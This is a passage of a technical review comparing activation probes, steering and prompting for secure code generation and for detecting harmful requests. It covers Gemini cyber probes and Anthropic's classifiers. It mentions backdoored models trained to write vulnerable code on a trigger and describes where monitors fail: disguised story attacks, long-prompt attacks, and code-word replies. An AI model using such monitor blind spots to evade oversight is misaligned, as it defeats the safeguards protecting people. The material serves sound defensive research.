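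The probe can also show when the model makes a decision. At temperature zero, the prompt completely determines the program, so running the model always predicts it perfectly. The probe tests how much of that outcome a simple classifier can recover from one vector. If it can predict a missing check at the last token of the prompt, something that influences that check was already present before the model wrote any code, which the model's answers in words could not show directly.

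Sternfeld and colleagues did not test a prompted predictor, so whether probing predicts better than asking is still an open question. They also did not test a classifier that sees only the words of the edited prompt.

### Predicting whether code will work

A related study, *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026), reports a much higher AUC. Di Cicco gave Qwen3-4B, a small open model, 444 programming problems and recorded the activations at the last token of each prompt. The model solved 40.1% of the problems at the first attempt, and a logistic regression on these activations predicted which ones with an AUC of 0.881. Prompt length alone gave an AUC of 0.657, since longer problems tend to be harder. After Di Cicco removed the part of each activation coordinate that length predicts linearly, the AUC was still 0.842.

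Di Cicco gives a margin of ±0.008, but this reflects only the variation across 50 splits of the same 444 problems. For a new set of 444 problems, a standard approximation gives about ±0.035, which is still too small to change the main result.

The higher score doesn't show that correctness is easier to predict than security, because Di Cicco's probe compares different problems, which range from easy to hard, and may mostly detect difficulty. A baseline using the problems' difficulty ratings or wording would have tested this. Some answers may also have failed only because they exceeded the limit of 1,024 tokens. The model got 266 problems wrong and fixed its solutions to only 20 of them, even with the error messages and up to four more attempts. Most of these failures look like a lack of ability, whereas the edited CWEval prompts often concern code that the model can write both securely and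 insecurely.

An earlier Anthropic study, from 2024, looked at models trained to misbehave when a trigger appeared, in some cases by writing vulnerable code. Simple linear probes could predict whether a prompt would set off the behaviour. But those models were deliberately trained to respond to a trigger, and ordinary security mistakes may have no such clear signal. Lbath and Amini note that linear probes in earlier work showed some ability to separate secure from insecure code, but only on toy datasets.

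### Signals while the model is writing

Wendlinger, Kowatsch and colleagues (2026), in *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation*, measured how closely Llama 3.1-8B's activations at each token of code pointed in a security direction. To find this direction, they showed the model pairs of secure and insecure snippets, labelled A and B, and averaged the difference in activations between choosing the secure snippet and choosing the insecure one. In a secure password function, the activations at three tokens aligned strongly with the direction. In a version that used the outdated MD5 algorithm, the activations at some tokens pointed the other way.

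Wendlinger and colleagues conclude that models are "often aware" of a flaw as they write it. They support this with an illustrative example, which doesn't show how often it happens. The activation at a token also reflects that token, so a signal on `md5` may mean that the model recognises the flaw just after writing it. A signal at the previous token would be needed to show that the model recognised the flaw beforehand.

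A monitor can also read the model's reasoning text. *SecReason* (2026) reports that reasoning models draft code early in their reasoning, well before they answer. Its system checks the draft against security rules, inserts a warning when a rule matches and lets the model continue. On tasks where the models otherwise introduced flaws, the share of runs ending in secure, working code rose from below 15% to between 72.8% and 98.1%. This is evidence that the models can repair flaws once warned, not that they would notice them on their own.

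Developers can also skip prediction and choose among several finished programs. Rahman and colleagues tested this on groups of up to six programs, each including both secure and insecure programs that worked. A random pick was secure 54% of the time. Choosing by a logit readout from a 32-billion-parameter model, run on each program, raised this to 74% with no training. The method can't help when every program in the group is insecure.

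Lbath and Amini place their probe between these approaches, screening each function as soon as a coding agent finishes it. The model reads the code, a previously prepared threat description of the surrounding module, static-analysis findings, and the places that call the function. Unlike Sternfeld and colleagues, Lbath and Amini also compare their probe with prompting. On the same input, the models' direct yes-or-no verdicts were 7.4 to 8.7 points less accurate than the probe.

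Reasoning closed most of that gap for one model. With GLM-5.3-Flash, VulTriage, a detector that makes several model calls, reached 59.2% and the probe reached 60.0%, a difference well within chance. VulTriage got more pairs entirely right (26.0% against 22.3%) but also got more of them backwards (7.6% against 2.3%). It took about six minutes per function, compared with 1.3 seconds for the probe. With the other two models, the probe was more than 5 points ahead of VulTriage.

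## Steer the activations to test whether the model uses the information

To test whether a model uses the information that a probe reads, a researcher can change the model's activations. If the model writes safer code after she adds a "secure" direction, that direction affects its behaviour. If nothing changes, the evidence is weaker, as it is with prompts, because the model may not use the direction or she may have added it at the wrong layer or strength.

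### Finding a direction and adding it

The usual way to find a direction needs the same kind of labelled examples as a probe. Let P be a set of secure examples, N a set of insecure ones and a(x) the activation for example x at a chosen layer. The steering vector is the difference between the two averages:

v = (1/|P|) Σ a(x) over P − (1/|N|) Σ a(x) over N

While the model writes, the researcher replaces the activation h at that layer with

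h′ = h + αv

Suppose activations have only two coordinates. Two secure functions have the activations (3, 1) and (5, 3), and two vulnerable ones have (1, 2) and (3, 4). The averages are (4, 2) and (2, 3), so v = (2, −1). The model is writing `read_document` and has reached `path = os.path.`. The next token could be `realpath`, as in the repaired function, or `join`, as in the vulnerable one. If the activation is (2, 3) and the output vectors are (1, 0) for `realpath` and (0, 1) for `join`, the tokens score 2 and 3. If these were the only possible tokens, the model would pick `realpath` 27% of the time. Adding the vector with α = 0.5 gives h′ = (3, 2.5) and raises this to 62%, and α = 1 raises it to 88%.

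In this example, the researcher adds the vector just before the model picks a word. If she adds it at an earlier layer, the remaining layers may strengthen it, cancel it or change it into something else.

### A correction for each weakness

Yu and colleagues computed a separate correction for each of the nine weakness types in SVEN. They tried the difference of means, the direction perpendicular to the probe's boundary, the same direction computed after PCA, and a small neural network that computes the correction from the current activation.

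At every token, nine probes check the current activation. For each weakness j whose probe signals a risk, the method adds the matching correction Δⱼ:

h ← h + α(t) · Δⱼ

Here t is the number of tokens written so far, and α(t) shrinks exponentially. Yu and colleagues added this fading because the corrections build up over a long text and make the output less meaningful. If α halved every 50 tokens, a correction at token 200 would have a sixteenth of its original strength, so it would do little to fix a missing check near the end of a long function.

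The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. Security is the share of programs in which CodeQL found none of the main weaknesses. HumanEval is a standard set of 164 short Python problems with tests, and the score is the share solved at the first attempt.

| Correction | Security (%) | HumanEval (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8 | 79.9 |
| Difference of means | 84.0 | 81.4 |
| Probe direction | 84.3 | 82.0 |
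| Probe direction after PCA | 82.9 | 82.0 |
| Trained network | 85.7 | 81.2 |
| Probe direction, added at every token regardless of risk | 81.7 | 77.0 |
| Probe direction, without fading | 85.8 | 69.6 |

The paper's abstract reports gains of 8.9 points in security and 2.1 points on HumanEval, but these come from different corrections. The trained network gained 8.9 points in security and 1.3 on HumanEval, while the probe direction gained 7.5 and 2.1. On HumanEval, 2.1 points is three or four problems, so it is safer to conclude that steering did no harm there than that it helped. Without fading, the model gained 1.5 points in security but lost more than 12 on HumanEval. Adding the corrections regardless of risk made both scores worse, so the probes provided useful information about when to apply them.

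The large gain was limited to the 7B model. The best correction raised security by 1.2 points for the 3B model and 0.7 points for the 14B model, both of which started from a higher score. Yu and colleagues also applied corrections from the coding models to general-purpose Qwen2.5 models of the same size. At 3B, security rose by 2.7 points. At 7B, it barely changed, and the HumanEval score fell by 3.8 points. At 14B, security fell from 63.6% to 58.2%, although this model had the most room to improve.

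One version of the PCA correction failed, with security at 6.3% and HumanEval at 19.8%. The paper's formulas suggest that it failed because it added the average activation to every correction. Converting a point back from PCA coordinates requires adding the average, but a direction is a difference between two points, so the average should cancel. Yu and colleagues instead take the failure as a sign that the space of activations is "elaborate".

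### One direction for security in general

Wendlinger and colleagues used a single security direction for all weaknesses. They computed it from Python pairs in CyberNative, the dataset that Xu and colleagues used to test BRACE, and using more than 50 pairs hardly changed it. Directions from Python, C++ and Java pairs were similar, with cosine similarities between 0.58 and 0.95, where 1 means the same direction.

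Besides their pair of password functions, they showed Llama 3.1-8B insecure snippets with four kinds of flaw, such as unsafe use of `eval` and improper memory handling. A linear classifier using just two dimensions of the activations told the four apart with an F1 of 0.72 at layer 14, up from about 0.4 in the first layers. The model therefore represents the kind of flaw when it reads code, although these kinds of code differ in much more than their flaws. Telling types apart was also the easier task for the probes of Melo and colleagues.

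They added the steering vector at one layer, for every token of the prompt and the answer. They chose the layer where adding it most often changed the model's choice between a secure and an insecure snippet. For most models this was layer 12 or 13, in the first half of the network.

They tested the method, SCS-Code, on CodeGuard+, a benchmark of 91 prompts covering 34 CWEs. Unit tests check whether the programs work, and CodeQL and a second static analyser check whether they are secure. The share of programs that both worked and were secure rose for all six models, by between 0.9 points (StarCoder2-7B) and 7.5 points (DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, from 52.8% to 60.3%). On CWEval, which tests security by attacking the programs instead of scanning them, this share rose by 1.1 to 3.3 points for the four models tested. Among programs that worked, the share that were secure rose by about 4 to 9 points.

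In DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, steering with the security direction may have made the code better in general, not just more secure. This model improved most, and its share of working programs also rose, from 80.3% to 84.4%. Wendlinger and colleagues computed a second direction from correct and deliberately broken programs. Its cosine similarity with the security direction was 0.44 for DeepSeek, but only 0.02 for Llama 3.1.

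### The format-reliability gap

*The Format-Reliability Gap* (Sandoval, 2026) presents steering as the repair for a specific fault. It summarises an April 2026 preprint in which Sandoval and his colleagues found that a model that has just written a vulnerability will often name it, explain the danger and write the fix when asked. This is better evidence of knowledge than a bare verdict, because always answering "yes" would not produce a correct explanation and a fix.

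They then followed the security information through the layers. In their account, the model represents the risky pattern from the early layers on, but this doesn't affect the output in the middle layers. At the final layer, the pressure to produce fluent code in the expected format outweighs the security information. In the best case, adding a steering vector for the relevant vulnerability type at that layer cut insecure output by 74%, with almost no extra computation. The typical reduction was smaller. Sandoval writes that general code quality held up.

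He leaves open whether one layer is responsible in other architectures and larger models, whether vectors for several risks can be combined, and whether steering still works on inputs designed to defeat it. In the other steering studies, Yu and colleagues also got their best results at the last block, but Wendlinger and colleagues found that adding their vector to late layers made almost no difference.

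The two results may be compatible, because Wendlinger and colleagues chose their layer by counting how often steering changed the model's answer to a question with the options (A) and (B). The secure snippet was (A) about half the time, so the averaged vector doesn't point towards either letter. Adding it at a late layer, just before the model answers, raises or lowers the scores of both letters by about the same amount. A late layer would therefore do badly on this test even if steering there strongly affected the code the model writes.

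### Which parts of the model drive insecure code

A researcher can also remove part of the model, rather than add to it as in steering, and see what gets worse. Yan and Yao (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation*, did this with attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. Llama 3.1-8B has 1,024 of them. For the test, they used 9,342 pairs of secure and vulnerable Python programs that the model had written, covering five weakness types.

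For each head, they set the output to zero and measured how the model's preference between the two programs changed. If ℓ is the average log-probability per token that the model assigns to a given program, then

preference = ℓ(secure program) − ℓ(vulnerable program)

effect of a head = preference without the head − preference with it

A negative effect means that the head was pushing the model towards the secure program.

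They also trained a probe on each head. The rank correlation between a head's probe accuracy and its effect was between −0.07 and 0.02 for every weakness, which is indistinguishable from zero. The head with the largest effect never ranked higher than 64th by probe accuracy. So probe accuracy is a poor guide to which heads influence the code. However, Yan and Yao removed only the 256 heads with the best probes, which are the top quarter, so a correlation could still exist across all the heads.

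The choice of heads also mattered for steering. Adding difference-of-means vectors lowered the share of programs that CodeQL flagged by an average of 8.8 percentage points across the five weaknesses when applied at the heads with the best probes, and by 20.8 points at the heads with the largest effects. Steering along the probe's own direction usually did worse than the difference of means, and in one setting it raised the share of programs with path traversal flaws by 10 points. Yu and colleagues found almost no difference between the two directions.

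Steering towards security alone made the programs less correct. Yan and Yao therefore added a second vector, computed from secure programs that worked and secure programs that didn't, at a separate set of heads. With both vectors, a method they call DuoSteer, the flagged share fell from 41.9% to 15.8% on average, and the share that GPT-4.1 judged correct rose from 57.7% to 65.2%. (The abstract gives the reduction as 26.9 points, but the results for each weakness average to 26.1.)

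Path traversal was the exception, as no setting of the two vectors gave Llama a better balance of security and correctness than no steering. In a repeat of the experiment with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, steering lowered the flagged share for path traversal by 2.9 points, or two of the 70 tasks.

### Restoring knowledge or changing words

These results show that the directions influence the code. The stronger claim, that steering revives knowledge the model already had, is harder to support, especially when the vector goes in at the last layer. There the activation feeds directly into the choice of the next token, and the exponential in that calculation splits into two factors:

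exp(uₖ · (h + αv)) = exp(uₖ · h) · exp(α uₖ · v)

The second factor depends on the token k but not on the code written so far, so steering at this point multiplies each token's odds by a constant. The factor is only roughly constant in most models, because they rescale the activation first. A list of tokens to favour and avoid would have much the same effect. On this reading, Yu and colleagues' method at the last block amounts to nine such lists that the probes switch on and off.

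Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested such a word list directly in *DeepGuard*. They fine-tuned code models on SVEN and gave every token a score that rose when it appeared in a secure training program and fell when it appeared in a vulnerable one. While the model writes, their method adds these scores to the model's own scores. In a command injection task, this made the model less likely to write the `f` that opens a formatted string and more likely to write `subprocess`. The table shows the results for the fine-tuned Seed-Coder-8B, in percent.

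| Word scores added while writing | Works | Secure among working | Works and secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.8 | 72.5 | 61.5 |
| Learned scores, fixed strength | 82.6 | 81.0 | 66.9 |
| Learned scores, strength set once from the prompt | 86.6 | 93.2 | 80.7 |
| Random scores | 70.2 | 87.0 | 61.1 |

Adding the same list of words at a fixed strength for every task raised the functional-and-secure rate by more than 5 points. Adjusting the strength to each prompt raised it by 19 points, although the list did not change in response to the code as the model wrote it. As with the probes of Yu and colleagues, much of the benefit came from deciding when to apply the correction.

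The random scores raised the secure share of working programs by more than 14 points while breaking many programs, so a steering study that reports only security could mistake this kind of damage for an improvement. Yan and Yao say that random directions had no effect in their experiments, but they give no figures. The word-list results come from one fine-tuned model and 18 test scenarios, so they show only that a list of words can produce gains of this size. The list also hurt ordinary programming, as Seed-Coder scored 72.1% on HumanEval with it and 79.6% without it.

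Huang and colleagues also measured how strongly a probe detects vulnerable code at each layer. In four of five models, the signal peaked before the last layer, which fits Sandoval's account. In the fifth, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, it was strongest at the last layer. Yu and colleagues reported their largest gain on this model, so that gain probably didn't come from restoring a faded signal.

*A steering vector for SQL injection vulnerabilities in Phi-1* describes a small experiment with a similar ambiguity. It used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another, on prompts with safe and unsafe database queries. It compared the probability of tokens typical of safe queries, such as `?`, with that of tokens typical of unsafe ones, such as `+`. Patching late layers had the largest effect, but one would expect this of almost any measure based on the next token.

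Steering in the middle of the network, as Wendlinger and colleagues did, is better evidence because the remaining layers have to process the vector before it can affect a word. Even there, the vector may be supplying the knowledge. Yan and Yao found that steering worked best when the training pairs all had a similar fix. For unsafe deserialisation, where a program rebuilds objects from untrusted data, about 71% of the secure versions just replaced a dangerous call with a safe one, and after steering no programs were flagged. For path traversal, more than half of the pairs had no single kind of fix, and steering failed. A vector averaged over many identical replacements may mainly push the model towards the safe call, much like a prompt that spells out the defence. This explanation is plausible but not established, because the study covered only five weakness types and code injection partly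 broke the pattern.

A researcher could test this by computing a steering vector from pairs with one kind of fix and applying it to tasks that need another. For example, she could leave out every pair that uses `realpath` and check whether the steered model still writes it. As a control, she could boost a list of words at the last layer by the same strength.

### When a static analyser gives the score

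Yu and colleagues measured security with CodeQL and correctness on a different set of problems, so they have no rate for programs that are both correct and secure. A steered program that leaves out the risky step counts as secure even if it doesn't do its job. Gibberish didn't usually count as secure, since the failed PCA version, which produced gibberish, scored only 6.3%.

Wendlinger and colleagues found that security scores can be misleading. When they placed a comment about security before the code, StarCoder2 often wrote only comments. Its security rate on CodeGuard+ was 81.7%, higher than with steering, but only 19.6% of its programs worked. Strengthening their steering vector had a similar but milder effect on Llama 3.1, whose security rate rose while fewer of its programs worked.

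Yan and Yao checked correctness with unit tests for three of the five weaknesses. For unsafe deserialisation, steering raised the share of Llama's programs that passed from 62.7% to 88.2%, so the model did not simply avoid the task. For cross-site scripting, the share fell from 86.3% to 78.4%. Security was still judged by CodeQL, a static analysis tool, so the gains of 1.1 to 3.3 points on CWEval are the most reliable estimate of how much steering helps against real attacks. They are much smaller than the gains measured by static analysis.

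### Steering against prompting

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), the best-known comparison of steering and prompting, concerns ordinary text. It measures how well a method can make a model include a given concept in its answers while still following the instruction and writing fluently. Prompting beat every steering method tested. A follow-up, *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025), trained the steering vectors with a better objective and narrowed the gap to prompting but did not close it.

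Steering mostly worked better than prompting in the studies on code, but their prompts were weak. Wendlinger and colleagues used the security comment as their prompt. The table shows the percentage of CWEval tasks that the models solved both correctly and securely, for a single attempt and for the best of ten.

| Model | Plain, one attempt | Comment, one attempt | Steering, one attempt | Plain, ten attempts | Comment, ten attempts | Steering, ten attempts |
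|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 13.6 | 13.0 | 16.8 | 30.6 | 36.1 | 38.3 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 16.8 | 17.0 | 20.1 | 37.0 | 40.7 | 42.7 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 19.0 | 13.1 | 20.1 | 38.9 | 51.0 | 41.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 17.0 | 11.8 | 18.9 | 35.8 | 46.3 | 39.0 |

On a single attempt, steering beat the comment for every model. Over ten attempts, the comment beat steering by more than 7 points for CodeLlama and Mistral. The comment made these two models write fewer working programs, but it led them to secure solutions for more of the tasks. A developer who wants one good program would therefore choose steering, but a researcher would learn more from the comment about what CodeLlama can write.

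BRACE, the prompt that names the likely weaknesses, raised the rate on the same benchmark by about 20 points over a prompt with no security instruction. Xu and colleagues used other models, so the comparison with steering is rough, but it suggests that a more specific prompt would have been a stronger baseline.

Yan and Yao used a stronger prompt that lists the pitfalls to avoid for the relevant weakness. The table compares it with their two steering vectors on Llama 3.1-8B. "Flagged" is the percentage of programs in which CodeQL found the weakness, and "correct" is GPT-4.1's judgement.

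| Weakness | Flagged: plain | Flagged: hints | Flagged: steering | Correct: plain | Correct: hints | Correct: steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal | 32.9 | 21.4 | 30.0 | 72.9 | 51.4 | 61.4 |
| Cross-site scripting | 54.9 | 15.7 | 3.9 | 90.2 | 86.3 | 82.3 |
| Code injection | 51.0 | 25.5 | 37.2 | 25.5 | 13.7 | 27.5 |
| Certificate checks | 5.9 | 9.8 | 7.8 | 41.2 | 33.3 | 60.8 |
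| Unsafe deserialisation | 64.7 | 11.8 | 0.0 | 58.8 | 15.7 | 94.1 |

Averaged over the five rows, the hints cut the flagged share by 25 points, almost as much as steering did. But correctness fell by about 18 points with the hints and rose by 7.5 with steering. Most of that gap comes from the last row, where the hints left few working programs. Other researchers have also seen a security prompt break programs, so the direction of this result is credible.

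The size of steering's lead is less certain. Yan and Yao chose the number of heads and the strength of each vector for each weakness by trying many settings on the test tasks, but used one fixed template for the hints. They rank the methods by the correct share multiplied by the unflagged share, which assumes the two are independent, rather than by the measured share of outputs that are both. When they chose the settings on separate data, steering's gain on this score was still large for cross-site scripting (35 points) and unsafe deserialisation (73 points), but for code injection it shrank from 4.7 points to 0.9. The model also always chose its most probable next token in these tests. With random sampling, the gain for unsafe deserialisation fell to 30 points.

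For tasks where the hints had turned a flagged program into an unflagged one, they also compared the change in the most influential head's activations with the steering vector. The two were almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity below 0.02 for every weakness. A prompt can therefore make the code safer without moving that head's activations along the steering direction. This weakens the case that steering restores the way the model normally applies its knowledge, though the comparison covers only one head per weakness.

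Hints and steering change the activations differently, so they might work better together. Adding steering to the hints improved the results for three weaknesses, but the combination beat steering alone only for path traversal and code injection. For path traversal, the combination still scored slightly below the plain model. Yan and Yao did not adjust the strength of the vectors for the new prompts.

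Huang and colleagues found that a simple safety instruction raised the functional-and-secure rate for three of five untuned models and lowered it for the other two. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the instruction raised the rate from 61.9% to 70.2%, while fine-tuning combined with the word list reached 73.4%. For Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, the instruction lowered the rate from 69.6% to 62.3%, while their full method reached 80.8%.

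Unlike prompting, steering and probing need access to the model's weights. Yu, Wendlinger, and Yan and Yao all experimented on models with 3 to 16 billion parameters, released in 2025 or earlier. Santos de Moura and colleagues found that compact models usually write less secure code than the flagship of the same family, and that in all five open-weight families, newer releases have a smaller gap between working and secure code. Steering may therefore have less to correct in a current open flagship. A fair test on such a model would tune the prompt and the steering vector on the same held-out tasks, and score both by attacking the finished programs.

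## Compare probes with prompted monitors on risky requests

Companies that run chatbots also have to choose between prompting and probing when they try to catch requests for help with cyberattacks or weapons. A prompted monitor is a language model that receives the conversation with an instruction to classify it. A probe is trained on the activations that the chatbot already computes while preparing its reply.

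### What each method costs

A language model performs about 2N arithmetic operations per input token, where N is its number of parameters, because it uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition. A monitor with 8 billion parameters therefore needs about 16 billion operations per token. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) compares such monitors with a probe on Llama-3.3-70B, whose activations have 8,192 numbers per token. The probe takes two weighted sums of these numbers, which McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues count as about 16,000 operations. For a 500-token conversation, the monitor needs about 8 trillion operations and the probe about 8 million.

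The probe takes a million times less compute only for a company that already runs the chatbot. Anyone else would first have to run the 70-billion-parameter model on the text, which takes 140 billion operations per token. The comparison also leaves out the work of collecting labels and training the probe, which a prompted monitor doesn't need.

### Detecting high-stakes conversations

McKenzie and colleagues call a conversation high-stakes if the text indicates that it might lead to significant harm. This includes innocent requests, such as asking for help judging whether a dam will fail. GPT-4o wrote about 8,000 training messages in pairs, one high-stakes and one low-stakes. In its first attempts, certain words made the label too easy to guess, so the researchers had it invent the situations before writing the messages, then filtered out examples whose labels could be guessed from such words.

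The researchers tested the probe on six datasets from other sources, including medical notes and conversations in which a model uses tools. GPT-4o labelled these too. They dropped the ambiguous cases and made half of each dataset high-stakes. For the prompted monitors, they compared the model's logits for "high-stakes" and "low-stakes", and used separate data to choose the best of four prompts for each model.

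The probe's mean AUC was 0.916. It beat every 1-billion-parameter monitor but lost to the prompted 27-billion and 70-billion models and to a fine-tuned 8-billion model. It is unclear whether the probe beat the prompted 8-billion model, because the paper reports that model's AUC as 0.877 in one appendix and 0.916 in another. The paper also reports two scores for the prompted 70-billion model, 0.929 and 0.970, both above the probe's. Asking that model to reason first did not help.

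Detection is weaker at strict thresholds than the mean AUC suggests. When McKenzie and colleagues allowed false alarms on 1% of low-stakes conversations, the probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones and the best monitor caught 55%. Single words could also mislead the probe. It rated a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, but not the same question without "emergency".

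The probe had an advantage because GPT-4o labelled both its training data and the test data, while the prompted monitors saw no labelled examples. Adding as few as 32 examples from the target datasets improved the probe, and with more examples it overtook the prompted 70-billion-parameter model. The researchers did not give the same examples to the fine-tuned monitors, so this result shows that a probe can adapt with few examples, but not that it adapts better than a fine-tuned model.

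### Why most alarms are false

Half of the conversations in these tests were high-stakes, but in real traffic harmful requests are rare, so false alarms outnumber real ones, as they did for vulnerable functions. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a probe flags 99% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, 100 are harmful and the probe catches 99. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless requests, which makes 9,999 false alarms. Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms, about 1%, are real. In general,

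odds that an alarm is real = odds before the alarm × detection rate / false-alarm rate

The odds that a request comes from an attacker start at 1 to 9,999, and a flag multiplies them by 99. A company that blocked every flagged request would therefore turn away about 100 harmless users for each attacker.

The company can instead send the flagged requests to a larger monitor and block only those that the monitor also flags. The table assumes that this monitor catches 95% of the harmful requests it receives.

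| System | Requests the monitor reads | Harmful requests caught | False alarms | Real alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe alone | 0 | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| Probe, then a monitor that flags 1% of the harmless requests it receives | 10,098 | 94 | 100 | 48% |
| Probe, then a monitor that flags 10% of them | 10,098 | 94 | 1,000 | 9% |

The monitor reads only 1% of the traffic, so running it costs about a hundredth as much as it would on all traffic. It helps more if its mistakes differ from the probe's. The harmless requests it receives are those the probe wrongly flagged, so its false-alarm rate on them will probably be higher than on ordinary traffic.

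McKenzie and colleagues also combined the two methods by sending the monitor only the conversations whose probe scores were closest to the median, then averaging the probe and monitor scores. For most monitors, this worked better than either method alone, and it often matched the monitor's own performance with a half or a third of the computation. Selecting conversations near the median suits a dataset that is half high-stakes, because the median falls among the doubtful cases. They do not recommend it for real traffic, where the median request is plainly harmless.

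### Google DeepMind's probes for cyber misuse

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks in the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash. These requests are hard to separate from legitimate ones because defenders ask many of the same questions. The researchers compared the probes with three Gemini models prompted to classify requests. They tried eight other prompts without a significant improvement.

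The table shows error rates in percent. "Long attacks" place a harmful request in a very long prompt full of code, and "disguised attacks" are requests that Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote as part of a story. The last column combines these and other tests, weighting false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks.

| Classifier | Ordinary requests flagged | Harmless security questions flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed | Weighted error |
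|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 0.3 | 14.1 | 8.6 | 6.1 | 20.7 | 2.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 0.2 | 6.7 | 16.0 | 13.4 | 33.9 | 2.21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, prompted | 0.7 | 25.5 | 11.4 | 55.4 | 41.8 | 3.71 |
| Best-window probe | 0.7 | 6.7 | 8.6 | 3.0 | 42.5 | 2.64 |
| Attention probe | 0.3 | 10.1 | 10.0 | 87.9 | 43.4 | 3.53 |
| Linear probe, mean over tokens | 1.1 | 11.4 | 13.7 | 99.1 | 47.6 | 6.18 |

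The linear probe missed nearly every long attack because it averaged over so many tokens that the harmful request had little effect on the score. A probe that used the highest-scoring tokens instead missed no long attacks but flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. For further experiments, the researchers selected the best-window probe, which averages the scores within every run of ten tokens and keeps the highest average. They trained it only on short prompts. Training an attention probe on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much.

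In Kramár and colleagues' table, Flash and Pro have a lower weighted error than every probe, although the paper claims that one of its probes outperforms all the language models. The best-window probe matched Flash on short attacks and beat it on long ones, but missed twice as many disguised attacks.

Their combined system lets a request through if the probe's score is below a lower threshold, flags it if the score is above an upper threshold, and otherwise has Gemini 2.5 Flash decide. Sending about 8% of requests to Flash gave a lower error than using either the probe or Flash alone, although the error bars are wide and overlap. The results informed Google's decision to use probes in its public Gemini products.

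### Anthropic's probe and classifier

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's system for protecting Claude against attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The system checks the reply as well as the request, because attackers had learned to spread a harmful question across a long text or to have the model answer in code words. It has to judge a reply while the model is still writing it.

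This makes the probe harder to train, because each label covers a whole conversation. Many harmful conversations open harmlessly, and ordinary training would push the probe to raise its score on those openings. Cunningham and colleagues first average the probe's scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd token cannot trigger an alarm. If z_t is the averaged score at token t, that token's error then counts in training with weight

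exp(z_t) / Σ exp(z_s), summed over all tokens s

Tokens with low scores get little weight, so the probe can rate a harmless opening as harmless. In a harmless conversation, the same rule gives the most weight to any token with a high score, where a false alarm would occur.

The probe reads the activations of every layer and scores all traffic. It escalated about 5.5% of conversations to a classifier that Anthropic fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. For those conversations, the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. Combining the scores helped because the probe and the classifier made different mistakes. On attack attempts, the probe's scores agreed less with the classifier's than two such classifiers' scores agreed with each other.

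Red-teamers paid by Anthropic to break the defences attacked four versions of the system. "Serious breaches" are attacks that obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Computing cost (previous system = 100) | Attempts | Serious breaches | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous system, separate checks of request and reply | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
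| One classifier for the whole conversation | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

The reduction in compute is large and clear. The improvement in security is less certain because it depends on one breach in 198,000 attempts. At the previous system's rate, that many attempts would have produced 3.7 breaches on average, and at most one about 12% of the time. Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the refusal rate fell 87% to 0.05%, from the 0.38% that Anthropic had published for its original system. Compared with the 0.073% in the table, the drop is about a third.

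These figures also show how much the classifier filters. Out of a million conversations, the probe escalated 55,000 and the full system refused 500. If one conversation in 10,000 were harmful and the system caught all of them, 100 of the 500 refusals would be correct.

Cunningham and colleagues tested the system on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025. They note that the probe alone flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifiers did, which is one reason to let it escalate conversations but not refuse them on its own.

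### More detailed probes for doubtful cases

A later stage doesn't have to be another language model. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, extend a linear probe with terms of higher degree. If z is the average activation over the tokens of a prompt, the score up to degree n is

b + w · z + Σₖ Σᵣ λₖᵣ (uₖᵣ · z)ᵏ, with k from 2 to n

Each λ is a learned weight, and each u is a learned direction. The squared terms respond to pairs of activation coordinates, the cubed terms to groups of three, and so on.

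The researchers train an ordinary linear probe first, freeze it, train the squared terms on top, freeze those, and continue to higher degrees. The score works as a classifier at every degree, so the system can stop early. With a margin of 0.1, for example, it adds the next terms only if the estimated probability of harm is between 0.1 and 0.9.

They tested this on WildGuardMix, a dataset with about 87,000 training prompts, using four models with up to 30 billion parameters. For some models and types of harm, the extra terms raised accuracy by up to 10% over a linear probe. Stopping early performed as well as the full version and used only slightly more parameters on average than a linear probe. The nonlinear probes for vulnerable code gained little, but most of them were trained on far fewer examples.

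This method is cheaper than calling a classifier but probably adds less new information, because every degree works from the same averaged vector.

### Harmless requests that sound harmful

Results for the same kind of probe vary between datasets. In *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026), probes on Llama-3.1-8B reached an F1 of 99% on one harm benchmark and 83% and 84% on two others. The paper concludes that safety information is linearly separable within models, but its probes have 12.6 million parameters, compared with about 4,100 for a linear probe on that model's last layer.

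The hardest test is to distinguish a harmful request from a legitimate one on the same topic, such as deploying malware and analysing it after an attack. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) trained probes for five models on openly harmful requests and ordinary instructions, and set each threshold to catch about 95% of harmful requests. The probes' AUC was at least 0.996 on similar data, but fell to between 0.70 and 0.86 on 70 matched pairs, where they blocked 69% to 99% of the legitimate requests.

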